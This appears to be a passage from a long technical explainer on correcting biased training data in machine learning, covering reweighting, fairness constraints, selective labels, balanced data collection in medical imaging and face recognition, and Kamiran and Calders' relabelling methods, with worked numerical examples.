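Reweighting is applied before training. In Blum and Stangl's version, the developer gives the disadvantaged group's positives extra weight until they make up the same share of their group as positives do in the advantaged group, here one half. The file with missing people has 100 positives and 300 negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 3. Among the people the model should accept, 67 positives then count as 200 against 100 negatives, so the model accepts these people again. The file with mislabelled people has 200 positives and 400 negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 2. The count among the people the model should accept is then 267 against 167, and the model accepts them here too. In both files the model still rejects the other 300.

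Blum and Stangl proved that reweighting recovers the best classifier under either fault alone, but it can fail if a file has both. In their example, the best classifier makes no errors and a quarter of the group is truly positive, so of 800 people, 200 are positive and 600 negative. If two-thirds of the negatives go missing and raters mislabel half of the positives, the file has 400 people, 100 of them labelled positive. That is still a quarter, so the two groups have equal base rates and reweighting changes nothing. But half of the 200 people who deserve acceptance are now labelled negative, and with slightly more mislabelling the model would reject them all.

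This reasoning holds only if the two groups actually have equal base rates. Suppose instead that the file is accurate and that 25% of one group repay, compared with 50% of the other. Matching the shares would again require a weight of 3, and the model would approve anyone in the first group with more than a 25% chance of repaying.

### What fairness constraints can recover

A developer can impose equal opportunity, equalized odds or demographic parity as a constraint during training. The algorithm then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the criterion on the training data. If those data are biased, the best classifier may fail the criterion and be excluded, or a worse one may satisfy it and appear to make fewer errors.

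Equal opportunity avoids the first problem in both of Blum and Stangl's models. On accurate data, the best classifier accepts 200 of the disadvantaged group's 300 positives. It accepts 67 of the 100 that remain when some positives are missing, and 133 of the 200 still labelled positive when some are mislabelled. The true positive rate is two-thirds each time, because the bias removes or mislabels positives at random.

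It also discourages rejecting the whole disadvantaged group. A model that did so would have a true positive rate of zero in that group, so it would have to reject everyone in the advantaged group as well. If the advantaged group also has 600 people, the model would make 33 fewer errors in the disadvantaged group and 100 more in the advantaged group. Total errors would fall only if the disadvantaged group made up more than three-quarters of the population.

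Blum and Stangl's theorem covers both faults together. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η the best classifier's error rate. Let β<sub>+</sub> and β<sub>−</sub> be the shares of its positives and negatives that stay in the file, and ν the share of the remaining positives that raters mislabel. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β<sub>+</sub>(1 − 2ν) − ηβ<sub>−</sub>] > 0 and

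(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β<sub>−</sub> − ηβ<sub>+</sub>(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality ensures that rejecting everyone causes more errors than the best classifier does, and the second ensures the same for accepting everyone. Both hold if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, η is below one third, and some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain. Under these conditions, it doesn't matter how many positives are mislabelled or how many people are missing.

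The theorem also requires the following:

- The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, which makes the true base rates equal.
- Its errors are spread evenly, so no type of person is harder to predict than another.
- People go missing, and raters mislabel them, at rates that depend only on their group and true label.
- The model can use a different rule for each group.
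- The developer has unlimited data.

Real prejudice may well break the third condition. If raters were harshest on women who had taken career breaks, the women who kept their positive labels would not be typical of all able women, so their true positive rate would be misleading.

Equalized odds works under the same conditions when positives are missing, but not when they are mislabelled as negatives. When the best classifier correctly predicts that a mislabelled person is positive, the prediction counts as a false positive. Its false positive rate for the disadvantaged group therefore appears to rise, here from 33% to 42%, while the rate for the advantaged group stays at 33%.

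Demographic parity fails when positives are missing. The best classifier accepts 167 of the 400 disadvantaged people left in the file, or 42%, compared with 50% of the advantaged group. Requiring equal rates therefore forces the algorithm to use a different rule. Reweighting is also meant to produce parity, but it succeeds on the same file because it equalises the labels without requiring equal predictions.

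Blum and Stangl's counterexample depends on missing people, so it doesn't support their claim that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong. Mislabelling removes nobody, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derived a separate condition for demographic parity. With a third of the positives mislabelled, their condition holds whenever the disadvantaged group makes up less than three-quarters of the population, the same limit as for equal opportunity. Their proof assumes the damage doesn't change selection rates, so the condition is reliable for mislabelling but not for missing people.

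A developer who measured accuracy on the mislabelled file would conclude that a successful correction had made the model worse. The best classifier's predictions differ from 233 of the file's 600 labels, while those of a model that rejects everyone differ from only 200.

### Relaxing the conditions

Sharma and Deshpande also proved that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, so equal opportunity fails to recover the best classifier if either is violated. They then showed that the same inequalities suffice even when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the error rate for every type of person stays below a limit that is less than one half. This limit replaces η.

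For data without such a limit, they considered a classifier that can abstain on uncertain cases, leaving them to a human. If the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, training on the damaged data recovers all of those decisions. This guarantee covers fewer cases as outcomes become more uncertain.

Their most general theorem applies to any data and any type of model, but the best model must satisfy equal opportunity and be robust. Robust here means that it would remain the best model if the probabilities of a positive label changed slightly, by an amount governed by a number ε. The theorem also limits the damage:

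(1 − ε)β<sub>−</sub> ≤ β<sub>+</sub> ≤ (1 + ε)β<sub>−</sub>.

With ε = 0.05, the theorem allows a file to lack most of the disadvantaged group, provided it keeps positives and negatives at rates within 5% of each other. The file that kept a third of the positives and all the negatives would need an ε of at least 0.67. The theorem allows more mislabelling. If nobody is missing, the share of positives that are mislabelled can be up to ε divided by r, which is 25% for a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

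All these results assume that the best model is fair on accurate data, but *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that it may not be. Suppose the best classifier would accept only 100 of the disadvantaged group's 600 members and is still wrong about a third of those it accepts and a third of those it rejects. It would accept 67 of the group's 233 positives, a true positive rate of 29%, compared with 67% in the advantaged group. An equal opportunity constraint would then lead the algorithm to a less accurate model even if nothing was wrong with the data.

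### Fair in the file, unfair in the population

A correction for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, can fail when labels exist only for selected people, such as the borrowers a lender approved. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that a model with equal true positive rates among selected people can have unequal rates in the whole population. The model then disadvantages the same group that faced stricter selection in the past.

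Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay. The lender approved all 100 in the first group. In the second it approved the 50 with high credit scores and only 10 of the 50 with low ones. A developer now sets a cutoff for each group so that the model accepts five-sixths of the repayers in the file. In the second group, those are the 50 people with high scores. When the model judges all applicants, it accepts 83% of those who would repay in the first group but only 50% in the second. Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap as

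gap in the population = (change in group 1's true positive rate) − (change in group 2's),

where each change is from the file to the population. Here it is 0 − (−33), or 33 percentage points.

They tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people police had stopped, it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in each racial group. They estimated that in the city's population it would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14 to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. The estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, people police stopped resemble everyone else in features such as the recorded reasons for suspicion. Officers stop people for those reasons, so the exact figures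 are doubtful.

This result is consistent with Blum and Stangl's because the two models differ in who is missing from the file. In Blum and Stangl's model, every repayer in a group has the same chance of being in the file, so those who remain are typical and their true positive rate is correct. In Kallus and Zhou's example, the lender chose by credit score, so the remaining repayers in the second group are mostly those with the strongest applications. A developer therefore has to know why people are missing before relying on a true positive rate measured in the file.

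Kallus and Zhou correct for this by weighting the records when measuring the rates. If the lender has kept its refused applications, it can estimate each applicant's chance of approval and weight each approved applicant by the inverse of that chance. An approved applicant who had a 20% chance then counts as five people. As with any correction for selective labels, the lender must have based its decisions on recorded features alone and given every type of applicant some chance of approval. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that such weights can make training unstable when the chances are small, because someone with a 2% chance of approval would count as 50 people.

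### Candidate corrections

| Fault | Candidate correction | Stage | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records of a group | Collect more records | Before training | The features and labels are sound |
| Positives missing at random | Reweight, or require equal opportunity | Before, or during | True base rates are equal |
| Positives mislabelled at random | Reweight, or require equal opportunity | Before, or during | True base rates are equal |
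| Both of these faults | Require equal opportunity | During | True base rates are equal and both inequalities hold |
| Outcomes known only for selected people | Weight by the inverse chance of selection | Before, and when measuring gaps | Selection used only recorded features and excluded no type of person |
| Label is a poor proxy in one group | Choose a better label | Before | The new label is equally accurate for every group |
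| Accurate records of an unjust world | Reweight, resample or relabel towards equal rates | Before | The difference should not count in this decision |

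## Collecting more data and weighting the sample

A developer can correct a dataset's coverage by adding records or by changing how much the existing ones count. Neither method changes existing labels or features, so both suit the heart-attack model but not the hiring model. Only adding records provides new information about a group.

### What a group's own records add

Chen and colleagues' learning curve counts only a group's own records. A model trained on everyone also learns about the group from other people's records, and Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for these:

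group's error = σ² × n<sub>g</sub><sup>−p</sup> + τ² × n<sup>−q</sup> + δ.

Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of training records from the group, n is the total number of training records, and δ is the floor. The sizes of σ² and τ² show how much of the error depends on the group's own records and how much on the total, and p and q set how fast each part shrinks.

Suppose that for the lender's minority σ² is 0.4, τ² is 1, δ is 5% and both exponents are 0.5. With 50 minority records among 1,000, the minority's error is 13.8%. Adding 150 minority records would lower it to 10.8%, while adding 150 majority records would lower it only to 13.6%. To reach 10.8% by adding only majority records, the lender would need nearly 700,000 records in total.

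If the developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero and other groups' records don't help. If the same rule fits everyone and the model learns it, σ is zero and it doesn't matter whose records the developer adds. Real data fall between these extremes, and one group may benefit more than another from other groups' records. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to skin images, they found that images of patients in the other age group improved the model's performance for people under 55 but barely improved it for people 55 and over.

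### When equal numbers are best

If p is the same for every group, the formula also gives the mix that minimises average error in the population. Each group's share of the file should be proportional to

(γ × σ²)<sup>1/(p + 1)</sup>,

where γ is the group's share of the population. If the lender's minority makes up 12% of applicants, σ² is the same for both groups and p is 0.5, the minority should make up 21% of the file. Returns diminish as records accumulate, so the smaller group gains more from each new one. A proportional sample is therefore not the best sample even for a lender who cares only about average error.

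Equal numbers would minimise the lender's average error only if σ² were about seven times as large for the minority. They make more sense for a developer who wants to minimise the worst-served group's error. The best mix is then half and half if both groups have the same error curve, but a group that is harder to learn needs more than half.

Rolf and colleagues varied the proportions of groups in five datasets while holding the total size constant. Average error barely changed across a wide middle range of proportions, though the errors of individual groups could change considerably. In the skin image dataset, average error rose sharply only when people aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the data. Developers can therefore often adjust the proportions to help one group without raising average error much.

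Finding the best mix in advance is harder. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy book reviews, then used it to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, this gave a lower worst-genre error than using equal or proportional numbers of reviews from each genre. But the recommendation depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new set of 20,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 14% over ten trials.

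AEquity, the Mount Sinai measure, also uses a small sample to guide collection. Its developers took 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from white patients, and estimated how hard the two groups' images were to learn separately and together. They recommended collecting equal numbers from each group if pooling made learning no harder, and prioritising one group otherwise. They then assembled 30,000 images for each diagnosis by this rule. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the gap in AUC fell by between 29% and 96.5%, but the groups' separate scores show that diagnosis did not always improve when the gap narrowed.

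| Diagnosis | AUC, white patients | AUC, Black patients | Reported fall in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 91% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29% |

Results for Black patients improved only for atelectasis. The pneumonia result is a case of levelling down, in which a gap narrows because the better-off group does worse. For consolidation, results worsened for both groups.

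### Sex balance in chest X-rays

The best-known evidence for balanced data comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. They trained models on sets containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, with the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease, and tested them separately on men and women. Over 20 random splits, models trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex made up only 25% of the training set, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data performed about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

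Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the analysis with one image per patient, because a few patients had supplied as many as 184. The share of women in the training data still mattered, but it did not explain every gap. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women. In CheXpert, another large collection, they did better on women regardless of the proportion of women in the training data.

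To test a proposed explanation, that breast tissue obscures the lungs, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, which suggests a problem in the NIH data that adding women's X-rays would not fix. The problem may be wrong labels, for which they found other evidence.

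### Newer evidence on medical images

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions using data with seven different ratios of men to women. The models did better on men when the training data were mostly male. When the data were balanced or had a mild or large female majority, the basic model did about equally well on both sexes. Sex gaps therefore came mainly from imbalance, although the effect depended on which sex was in the majority.

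For age, by contrast, models did best on patients aged 50 and under whether the training set leaned young, leaned old or had equal numbers in five age bands. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. Their comparison is not quite fair to the older-leaning set, which had 2,348 images, while the younger-leaning one had 4,740. But size cannot explain why models trained on the balanced set, which had 4,120 images, also did worse on older patients.

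Balanced sampling also only partly corrected the bias in a pneumonia-detection model described in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*. With balanced sampling alone, the AUCs for men and women still differed by 0.027. Adding adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that penalises a model for encoding a patient's sex, reduced the difference to 0.003. Together, the two methods reduced the excess of false alarms among women but widened the gap in true positive rates, because the rate rose more for men.

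For some groups, changing their share of the training data hardly affects how well a model does on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data (the data for the last stage of training) contained only older patients or none. But a skin-image model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

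Neither a group's earlier share of the data nor its earlier error rate reliably predicted which groups would benefit. A better guide was how far apart the model placed the groups internally. Before a classifier gives its answer, it turns each image into a list of numbers. If healthy older and younger patients get similar lists, and so do sick ones, then whatever the model learns from one group carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a limit on how much the mix can matter when a developer retrains only the model's last layer:

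change in group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where ε is the largest difference between the groups' distributions of lists, among people with the same label. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

In two large radiology models, the type of image, such as a frontal or side view, separated the lists more than race or sex did. Balancing the views or imaging procedures raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing race or sex changed little. These findings don't overturn Larrazabal and colleagues' result, because they trained entire networks on the X-rays, whereas much of the newer work retrained only a small part of an existing model. Alloula and colleagues found effects up to ten times as steep when they trained more of the model. A developer who starts with a broadly trained model should expect a smaller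 gain from balancing than one who trains from scratch.

### Newer evidence on faces

After *Gender Shades*, companies collected more images to reduce the errors it had exposed, and Rolf and colleagues note that this often raised overall accuracy as well. In most later experiments, gaps between groups shrank, but overall accuracy sometimes fell. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared a balanced face dataset with two existing ones. With the balanced dataset, the largest gap in true positive rates between racial groups fell by more than half, and overall accuracy fell modestly.

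*SynthFaces* (2026) used 500,000 generated faces to train a model that checks whether two pictures show the same person. On five benchmarks, the highest error rate among racial groups was on average 1.10 times the lowest, compared with 1.53 times for a model trained on an earlier generated dataset. This model was less accurate overall, however, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether it made fewer errors on the worst-served group.

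In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one face recognition model on four ethnic groups in equal numbers, and four other models on data that left out one group each. The balanced model had the highest average accuracy, 93.98%, but it was also trained on a third more images, which may account for some of its advantage.

Equalizing the number of people or images in each group seems a reasonable first step for face data, but not enough on its own. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites earlier work in which equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and investigates lighting instead. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a model learns more from some images than from others in the same ethnic category, so equal counts may still leave the data unbalanced.

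### Generated answers from English learners

Sometimes there are hardly any people to collect more data from. Wang and colleagues found very few high-scoring English learners when they studied automated scoring of science answers. Their method, BRIDGE, uses the language model GPT-4o to write new answers that combine the science in a fluent pupil's top-scoring answer with the phrasing of an English learner's answer. A second model discards any answer it rates as unlikely to come from a real pupil.

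Wang and colleagues tested this on short answers to five questions in a Californian science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Each question had about 200,000 answers, but to imitate a small dataset they trained on only 1% of the usual training data, or about 1,400 answers per question. Perhaps 5 to 25 of those came from high-scoring English learners. They then added 20 more answers of this kind by one of four methods. The table shows the amplification, which is the number of percentage points the model added to the existing gap in top scores, averaged over ten runs.

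| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

Copies and paraphrases had little effect on most questions, since they repeat the same few answers. BRIDGE reduced amplification on four questions and hardly changed overall accuracy. Every method, including using real answers, made results worse on question 4. BRIDGE scored better than real answers on three questions, but its lead was large compared with the variation between runs only on question 5.

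BRIDGE gives every generated answer the top score without asking a human rater. Its filter checks whether an answer sounds like a pupil wrote it, but not whether the rewriting kept the science intact. The method also assumes that high-scoring learners write like other learners, and that a scorer can separate what pupils know from how they express it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this separation may fail where language is part of what the test measures, and they have not tried the method on long essays.

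*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes RoentGen-v2, which generates chest X-rays for a requested disease, sex, age and race. AEquity's developers warn that generated data may not be able to replace good data collection, because large models can get worse when trained on other models' output.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

If collecting is impossible, a developer can make each record stand for the people like it who are missing. As in Kallus and Zhou's correction, the weight is the inverse of a person's chance of being in the file. When the developer knows only the group shares, the equivalent weight is

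weight = share of the use population / share of the file.

These weights don't depend on the label, unlike those that make group and label independent.

Suppose the lender moves into a city where the minority will make up 20% of applicants. The lender's file has 1,000 records, of which 50, or 5%, are from the minority. Each minority record gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each of the other 950 gets 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The minority now counts as 200 records and everyone else as 800.

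The weighted file is less informative than 1,000 records drawn in the right proportions. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n<sub>eff</sub> = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the lender, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²), or about 679. Averages over the weighted file are roughly as uncertain as those from 679 unweighted records. With only five minority records, each would need a weight of 40, so one mislabelled person would count as 40 people, and the effective size would fall to 116.

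Weighting does not make results about the minority itself more precise. All 50 of its records have the same weight, so a measured error rate of 10% still has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Collecting 150 more minority records would halve the standard error.

In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting helped most when a group's share of the training data was tiny, but it helped less than a well-chosen mix of groups would have. Weighting had little effect on models predicting income and course completion, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

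Weighting also corrects only for differences that the dataset records. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how faithfully a language model follows its own written reasoning, both on the problems it solved correctly and on all problems. Because the score on all problems was known, the study could check directly how well weighting recovered it. Weighting the correctly solved problems by their number of steps removed only 23% of the gap between the two scores, and left any other differences between the two sets of problems uncorrected.

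A sample that closely matches the population can therefore still mislead. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) describes weights that brought a genetic sample close to UK census figures. It also warns that if unmeasured factors determine who takes part, weighting will change the results and may falsely suggest that the bias is gone.

Weighting cannot represent people who had no chance of entering the file. Their weight would be the inverse of zero, which is undefined, and in practice they have no records to weight. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) discusses the same problem in drug discovery, where chemists may consistently exclude compounds with a structural warning sign. The archive then has no outcomes for these compounds, so any estimate for them must come from outside evidence or assumptions.

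Weighting by broad groups can hide gaps within them. If all 50 of the lender's minority records came from men, a weight of 4 would still bring the minority up to 20%, but the men's records would stand in for those of minority women.

### When an added source does harm

The scaling formula assumes that new records resemble the old ones from the same group, but records from another hospital or company may not. *When More is Less* (2023) combined chest X-rays from different hospitals and found that adding a second source lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases. This happened even though the added images came from the same hospital as the test images and so should have helped most.

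The likely cause is shortcut learning. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, a model trained on both can raise its estimate for every image from that hospital's scanner. It will then give more false alarms there and miss more sick patients at the other hospital. A model trained on either hospital alone could not have learned this shortcut, because the scanner would not have been correlated with the disease.

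Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off between the benefit of a larger dataset and the harm from adding a source that differs from the existing data. In their tests on health data, adding sources sometimes reduced both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. They suggest measuring how much a candidate source differs from the existing data before adding it. A developer can check this roughly by using the proxy test to predict each record's source instead of its group. If the AUC is high, the developer should run a trial to compare errors by group with and without the new source.

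Later work supports the warning but does not show which sources to add. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hulkund and others in which a well-chosen subset outperformed the full dataset in a particular setting. Alloula and colleagues' own measure of separation might help with choosing sources, but they tested it only on datasets of constant size and left growing datasets to future research.

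### Consent, cost and exploitation

Targeted data collection places the greatest burden on the people whom earlier datasets neglected. Rolf and colleagues note that it can subject a group to extra surveillance or bypass its members' consent, and AEquity's developers point to a long history of mistrust among patients.

Google's attempt to collect more varied faces for its Pixel 4 phone shows how data collection can go wrong. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contract workers had been told to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to offer them $5 gift cards for a face scan. Some workers said managers had encouraged them to hide that they were recording. Google suspended the project. More varied images could have made face unlock work better for people with dark skin, but that did not excuse deceiving the people who supplied them.

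Proper consent and payment are expensive. FHIBE cost Sony $74 per image, so it is worth first checking whether more records would help, using a learning curve or a measure of separation. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse such a check as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. A model that is insensitive to the balance of white and non-white patients may still need more records from one of the many groups that "non-white" combines.

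## Reweighting, resampling and relabelling

Inclusion weights can correct a dataset with too few people from some group, but not labels that reflect prejudice, because an accepted woman and a rejected woman get the same weight. Kamiran and Calders proposed three corrections that change the link between group and label: reweighting (which they spell "reweighing"), resampling, and relabelling (which they call "massaging"). All three give every group the same base rate in the training data, which the developer then uses to train an ordinary model. They therefore suit someone who believes that the groups' true rates are equal, or that any difference should not count in the decision.

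### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the methods with ten applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The score in the table is each applicant's chance of acceptance, estimated by a simple model trained on the same ten records.

| Applicant | Job type | Outcome | Score | Weight | Copies after preferential sampling | Outcome after relabelling |
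|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Board | Accepted | 98% | 0.75 | 1 | Accepted |
| Man 2 | Board | Accepted | 98% | 0.75 | 1 | Accepted |
| Man 3 | Board | Accepted | 89% | 0.75 | 1 | Accepted |
| Man 4 | Healthcare | Accepted | 69% | 0.75 | 0 | Rejected |
| Man 5 | Healthcare | Rejected | 30% | 2 | 2 | Rejected |
| Woman 1 | Board | Accepted | 93% | 1.5 | 1 | Accepted |
| Woman 2 | Healthcare | Accepted | 76% | 1.5 | 2 | Accepted |
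| Woman 3 | Education | Rejected | 40% | 0.67 | 0 | Accepted |
| Woman 4 | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 | 1 | Rejected |
| Woman 5 | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 | 1 | Rejected |

Reweighting compares how common each combination of sex and outcome is with how common it would be if the two were unrelated:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Half of the applicants are women, and the employer accepted 60% of all applicants. If sex made no difference, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the file. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women make up 30% instead of the expected 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. Accepted men each get 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the one rejected man gets 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. The weighted file still totals ten applicants, with three women and three men accepted and two of each rejected,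 so both acceptance rates are 60%.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, resampling gets the same effect by copying and deleting records until the file contains three acceptances and two rejections for each sex. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random within each combination of sex and outcome. Preferential sampling chooses those nearest the borderline between acceptance and rejection. Here it deletes the rejected woman with the highest score and the accepted man with the lowest, and it duplicates Woman 2 and Man 5. In a larger file, a record and its new copy move to the end of the ranking, which prevents the method from copying the same person repeatedly.

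Relabelling changes outcomes in pairs. Each swap turns one rejected woman into an accepted one and one accepted man into a rejected one, so the number of acceptances stays the same. The number of swaps needed is

gap × women × men / all applicants = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

Relabelling swaps the labels of Woman 3 and Man 4, the two people whom preferential sampling deleted. In the lender's file, where the base rates were 30% for 50 minority borrowers and 50% for 950 others, the formula gives 9.5 swaps. The developer rounds up to 10, which leaves the base rate slightly higher for minority borrowers, at 50% against 48.9%.

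### Why the methods pick borderline cases

Changing a borderline record disturbs the model least, because the data give little evidence for either label. The choice also rests on a theory of how prejudice works. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a decision-maker who scores each applicant on merit, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. This changes the outcome only for people close to the cutoff. The St George's program worked in much the same way, deducting three points from the average woman.

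The theory fits less well if some raters reject a group outright, because the able women they turn away may be far from the borderline. The ranking is also affected by the prejudice it is meant to correct. The model that scores the applicants learned from the prejudiced outcomes, so it may give low scores to the women whom the raters treated worst, and the correction would then promote somebody else. Reweighting and uniform sampling avoid this problem because they treat everyone with the same sex and outcome alike.

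### What parity costs in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders also worked out the least accuracy a model must give up to narrow a gap. They began with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every recorded label. If the number of acceptances has to stay the same, then

loss of accuracy = 2 × p × (1 − p) × reduction in the gap,

where p is one group's share of the file. For the ten applicants, closing the gap costs 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, since two of the ten predictions must contradict the records. If the number of acceptances may change, the cost is the smaller group's share times the reduction. In both cases the relation is linear, so the last point of parity costs as much as the first.

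If an imperfect classifier with accuracy a changes predictions at random within each group, its expected loss of accuracy is 2a − 1 times that of a perfect classifier, because some changes correct mistakes. A classifier that produces scores can lose less by first changing the predictions it is least sure of. Those changes reduce accuracy only a little, and later changes reduce it more because they affect predictions the classifier is more sure of. Kamiran and Calders showed this by experiment and did not attempt a full proof.

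These calculations allow the classifier to use a person's sex in its predictions, which the three corrections are meant to avoid. Kamiran and Calders assume the developer wants the most accurate model that has no gap and doesn't use the sensitive attribute for prediction. They also assume the developer needs about as many acceptances as the data contain, as a bank with limited funds would.

Accuracy is the most doubtful of these aims. Kamiran and Calders concede that requiring it is debatable if the labels record prejudiced decisions. They keep it because any alternative measure would require guessing which records are wrong, and would give better scores to methods that made the same guess.

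The main test in their own work, now about fifteen years old, used US census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. They corrected only the training data and tested on unaltered records. With a decision tree trained on the original data, the gap between the sexes in predicted high earnings was 16.48 points and accuracy was 86.05%. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, to 84.3%. Because women made up a third of the records, getting the same reduction by randomly changing the tree's predictions would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points.

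Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity in these tests, with reweighting and uniform sampling somewhat behind. The effect of a correction also depended on the model, so balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, predicts from the labels of the k most similar records. When Kamiran and Calders raised k from 1 to 19, which makes the classifier less sensitive to single records, accuracy rose but so did the gap between groups.

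The methods also deal with one sensitive attribute at a time. Kamiran and Calders point out that an employer might favour white women and disadvantage Black women, in which case a single weight for all accepted women would be wrong for both. Correcting bias in one attribute can also worsen it in another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) found that weighting patients by how deprived their neighbourhood was made racial bias worse. Weighting by language created a new bias, raising the true positive rate of patients who did not speak English from 0.91 to 1.35 times that of English speakers.

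### Gaps with a legitimate explanation

Equal base rates are the wrong target if the groups differ in something that may legitimately affect the decision. Žliobaitė and her co-authors describe a hypothetical university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Most women apply for medicine, which is harder to get into, and most men apply for computer science.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
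|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Accepted after correction | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The university accepts 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. To see how much of this comes from the choice of programme, Žliobaitė and colleagues ask what gap would remain if each programme treated the sexes equally. They set the fair rate for a programme halfway between its rates for men and women, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Then

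explained gap = sum over programmes of [P(programme | man) − P(programme | woman)] × fair rate,

or (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points. The other 10 points are unexplained, and only those need correcting.

The programme's overall acceptance rate would be a biased choice of fair rate because it already reflects the prejudice. Medicine accepts 17% of its applicants overall, partly because most of them are women and the university marks women down. Using the overall rates of 17% and 43% would give an explained gap of 15.6 points and wrongly attribute more than a third of the unexplained gap to a difference between programmes.

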